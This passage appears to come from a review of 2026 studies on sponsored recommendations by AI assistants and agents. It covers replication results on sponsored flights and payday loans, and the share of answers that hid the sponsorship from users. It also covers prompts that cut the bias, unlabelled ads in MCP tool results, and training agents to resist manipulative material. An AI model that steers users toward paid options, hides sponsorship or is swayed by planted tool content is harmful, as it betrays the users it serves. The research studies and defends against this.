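Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two models from the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models favoured sponsors more often when the user seemed well off. For GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

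Maier and colleagues also claim a close numerical match. Their formula for GPT-3.5's choices has a fitted constant of 0.81, compared with 0.86 in the original table. But the two numbers are probably on different scales. All the constants in the original table lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities would, whereas 0.81 is a log-odds value that corresponds to a probability of 69%. The general pattern is better evidence that the findings hold.

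The first attempt at the replication went badly wrong in three ways, because the original paper's description left out details of the software:

- The researchers gave the model that judged the answers too little room to write. It spent its allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program recorded a sponsored rate of 4.7% when the true figure was many times higher.
- Some models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The program looked elsewhere, stored a blank and never judged the answer.
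- The judge read the models' private reasoning as well as their answers. It saw the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the user had learned of the sponsorship, which made the concealment rate 3% instead of roughly 96%.

Even after these fixes, the results depended on which model judged the answers. On the same 1,000 answers from the open models, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, while gpt-oss-120b counted 65% and GPT-4o-mini 71%. A difference of a few points between two assistants therefore means little unless the same judge scored both.

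### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then added short requests to the user's message in the flight test. The table gives the share of answers that still recommended the sponsored flight.

| The user's added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
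| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request is at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long. It asks for a table and tells the model to choose by price. For the open models, the price rule alone achieved nearly all of the reduction, so the table may add little there. The table may matter more when the user can't express her wishes as one rule, because she could then read the prices and schedules and decide for herself.

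This filter depends on the models reporting facts honestly, which they did in the flight tests, and on the list of flights being complete. If the company left the cheapest flight out of the data it gave the assistant, a neutral table would leave it out too. The researchers didn't test the requests against a firmer instruction, such as never to compare prices.

The worst result in the replication was for payday loans, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted in all 200 trials and the open models promoted in 958 of 1,000. These counts may be somewhat too high, because the program counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the answer was warning against the loans. Maier and colleagues checked 30 answers and estimated an error rate below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate several times higher.

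Maier and colleagues argue that comparison wouldn't protect these users, because someone in financial distress can't shop around. They didn't try the requests on this case, so the claim is untested. A table of payday lenders would probably also steer the user toward finding the cheapest one, when she may need to negotiate with her creditors or not borrow at all. They conclude that safety training is the only remaining control. Claude's refusals in the original study suggest that a model can learn to decline, but a company could also refuse such sponsors.

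### Advertisements that agents read

A user who has a software agent shop for her may never see the advertisements the agent receives. The agent calls outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server describe its tools and return results. These results go into the language model's context, where a paid item is text like everything else.

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for servers that return advertising. They followed traces that operators leave when setting up a server, such as directory entries, software packages, security certificates and configuration files on GitHub. They contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 responded and listed their tools. They then sent test queries to read-only tools and had language models check the suspicious results.

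Evidence of advertising appeared on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that responded, and 226 of these returned ads to the test queries. Only 52 of 122,656 packages that run on a user's own machine contained ads. The true number is probably higher, because many servers require a login. The count also gives a popular server the same weight as one nobody uses, so it doesn't show how often agents meet ads.

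Server operators placed most of the ads whose origin the researchers could trace. These were mainly affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if someone buys. If the server would have returned the same result anyway, the link changes who earns money but not the advice. But affiliate links also give the operator a reason to rank shops that pay higher commissions above others.

Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 5.5% included an explanation of why the server had selected them. About 65% of the links hid their destination. When the researchers changed a query from a general question to one about buying, the servers often returned different ads, but each tool's labelling stayed the same.

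Pouryousef and colleagues measured what servers sent, but not what agents did with it. In controlled experiments they review, a "sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item, and a better position in the list or more promotional wording could also shift their choices. The label had less effect when the agent's instructions said it was acting for a booking platform. An operator that labels its ads can therefore expect to lose sales to one that doesn't. The researchers propose a standard field for each paid item, which the user's software would display regardless of what the model wrote. Operators would still have to fill it in truthfully, though software could check some entries against the links.

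More reasoning may not protect an AI agent from design tricks such as preselected options. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models that operate screen interfaces and found that these tricks influenced them. Reasoning changed which tricks worked best but didn't remove the effect.

### Training an agent to resist

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models to resist what they call manipulative information uptake. In each case, the agent gets its user's constraints and preferences, a set of options and some evidence that the user has authorised it to rely on. The researchers work out the best option from this evidence alone, then add manipulative material, such as a made-up endorsement or a false deadline. The agent passes if it still chooses that option.

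The agent must also give reasons that the authorised evidence supports. Its reward is

R = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F,

where D is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise, and F is the average support for its stated reasons, from 0 to 1. A right choice with good reasons earns 1, a right choice with unsupported reasons earns 0.5, and a wrong choice earns −0.5 at most. The researchers use this reward for reinforcement learning, comparing several of the model's answers to each case. The same training teaches the model to keep private facts, such as the user's maximum budget, from the other side.

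The table shows how often each model chose the right option. The "loyalty prompt" is an instruction to protect the user's interests, given without any training.

| Model | No help | Loyalty prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 73% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 64% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 52% | 54% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 83% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 87% | not trained |

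Training helped all three small models, but the smallest did better with the prompt, and none matched the two large models. Between 91% and 99% of the trained models' reasons were supported, partly because the models gave fewer reasons. A model trained on only one of the two skills did better at that skill than a model trained on both. After training, Qwen3-4B did no worse on four tests of mathematics and story understanding, but Huang and colleagues checked only one training run of one model.

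The benchmark probably understates what an agent loses by resisting manipulation. Its manipulative material never contains anything useful, so an agent can ignore all of it without losing anything. A real sponsor's page mixes a false deadline with a true price, and an agent that learned to dismiss the whole page could miss a good offer. This kind of training also protects users only if the agent works for them, so it doesn't help when the agent's operator takes the commission.

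### What a label tells the user

According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT early in 2026. An audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues, cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the answer, separate from the model's text. The flight tests involved an assistant that knows who the sponsors are while it writes its answer, so they don't describe ChatGPT's ads.

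Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose keeping ads separate from the model's answer. The model writes an answer without ads, and the company then inserts marked, pre-screened ads between the paragraphs. Advertisers bid on broad topics, such as hotels or airlines, and never see the user's question. To value each position, the auction multiplies each bid by the probability that the surrounding text is about the bid's topic. A $2 bid from an airline counts as $1.60 beside a paragraph that is 80% likely to be about flights. The auction aims to maximise the combined gains of advertisers and the company but doesn't count the user's gain, so a relevant ad may still be a bad deal for her.

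*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. People generally preferred positions that made the ad harder to see, and labelling the ad shifted the preferred position towards the end of the answer. The study measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them choose well. An unlabelled ad in the middle of an answer may read smoothly because the reader doesn't recognise it. Ordinary quality tests might not reveal this problem. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

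A label shows the user which way a recommendation may be biased, but not by how much. Suppose one of two hotels is a sponsor, and each is equally likely to suit her better. The assistant always recommends the sponsor when it is the better hotel. If the assistant also recommends the sponsor 20% of the time when it is the worse hotel, the sponsor is the better choice in 83% of the cases where it is recommended. If the assistant does so 80% of the time, the figure is 56%. The recruiter could judge how much to trust the professor's letter because she knew how many weak students he recommended, but this user sees the same label in both cases and doesn't know how often the assistant recommends the sponsor when it is the worse hotel.

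She learns something from a recommendation without a label. In this example, the assistant recommends the other hotel only when it is better, so she can rely on that advice completely under either rule. But she must be sure the company labels every sponsor. Where nine in ten ads are unlabeled, as on the tool servers, she learns very little from a missing label.

### When a sponsored message helps

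In the flight tests, the sponsored option always cost more, so hearing about it could only waste the time of a user who had already chosen. Real sponsors sometimes have the better offer, and their ads are worth reading if good offers are common enough to justify the time spent. The ads also need to show the price and important conditions so that users can tell good offers from bad ones.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that a more capable model can understand a user's needs better, which helps the company match ads to her. Advertising can also pay for a service she would otherwise have to buy. But a company that sells an ad-free plan has a reason not to make the free one too good, because paying customers might switch to it. Those customers are buying more honest advice, somewhat as the receivers did in Sreenivas and Larson's contracts, but they still have to take the company's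 word that no sponsor influences the advice.
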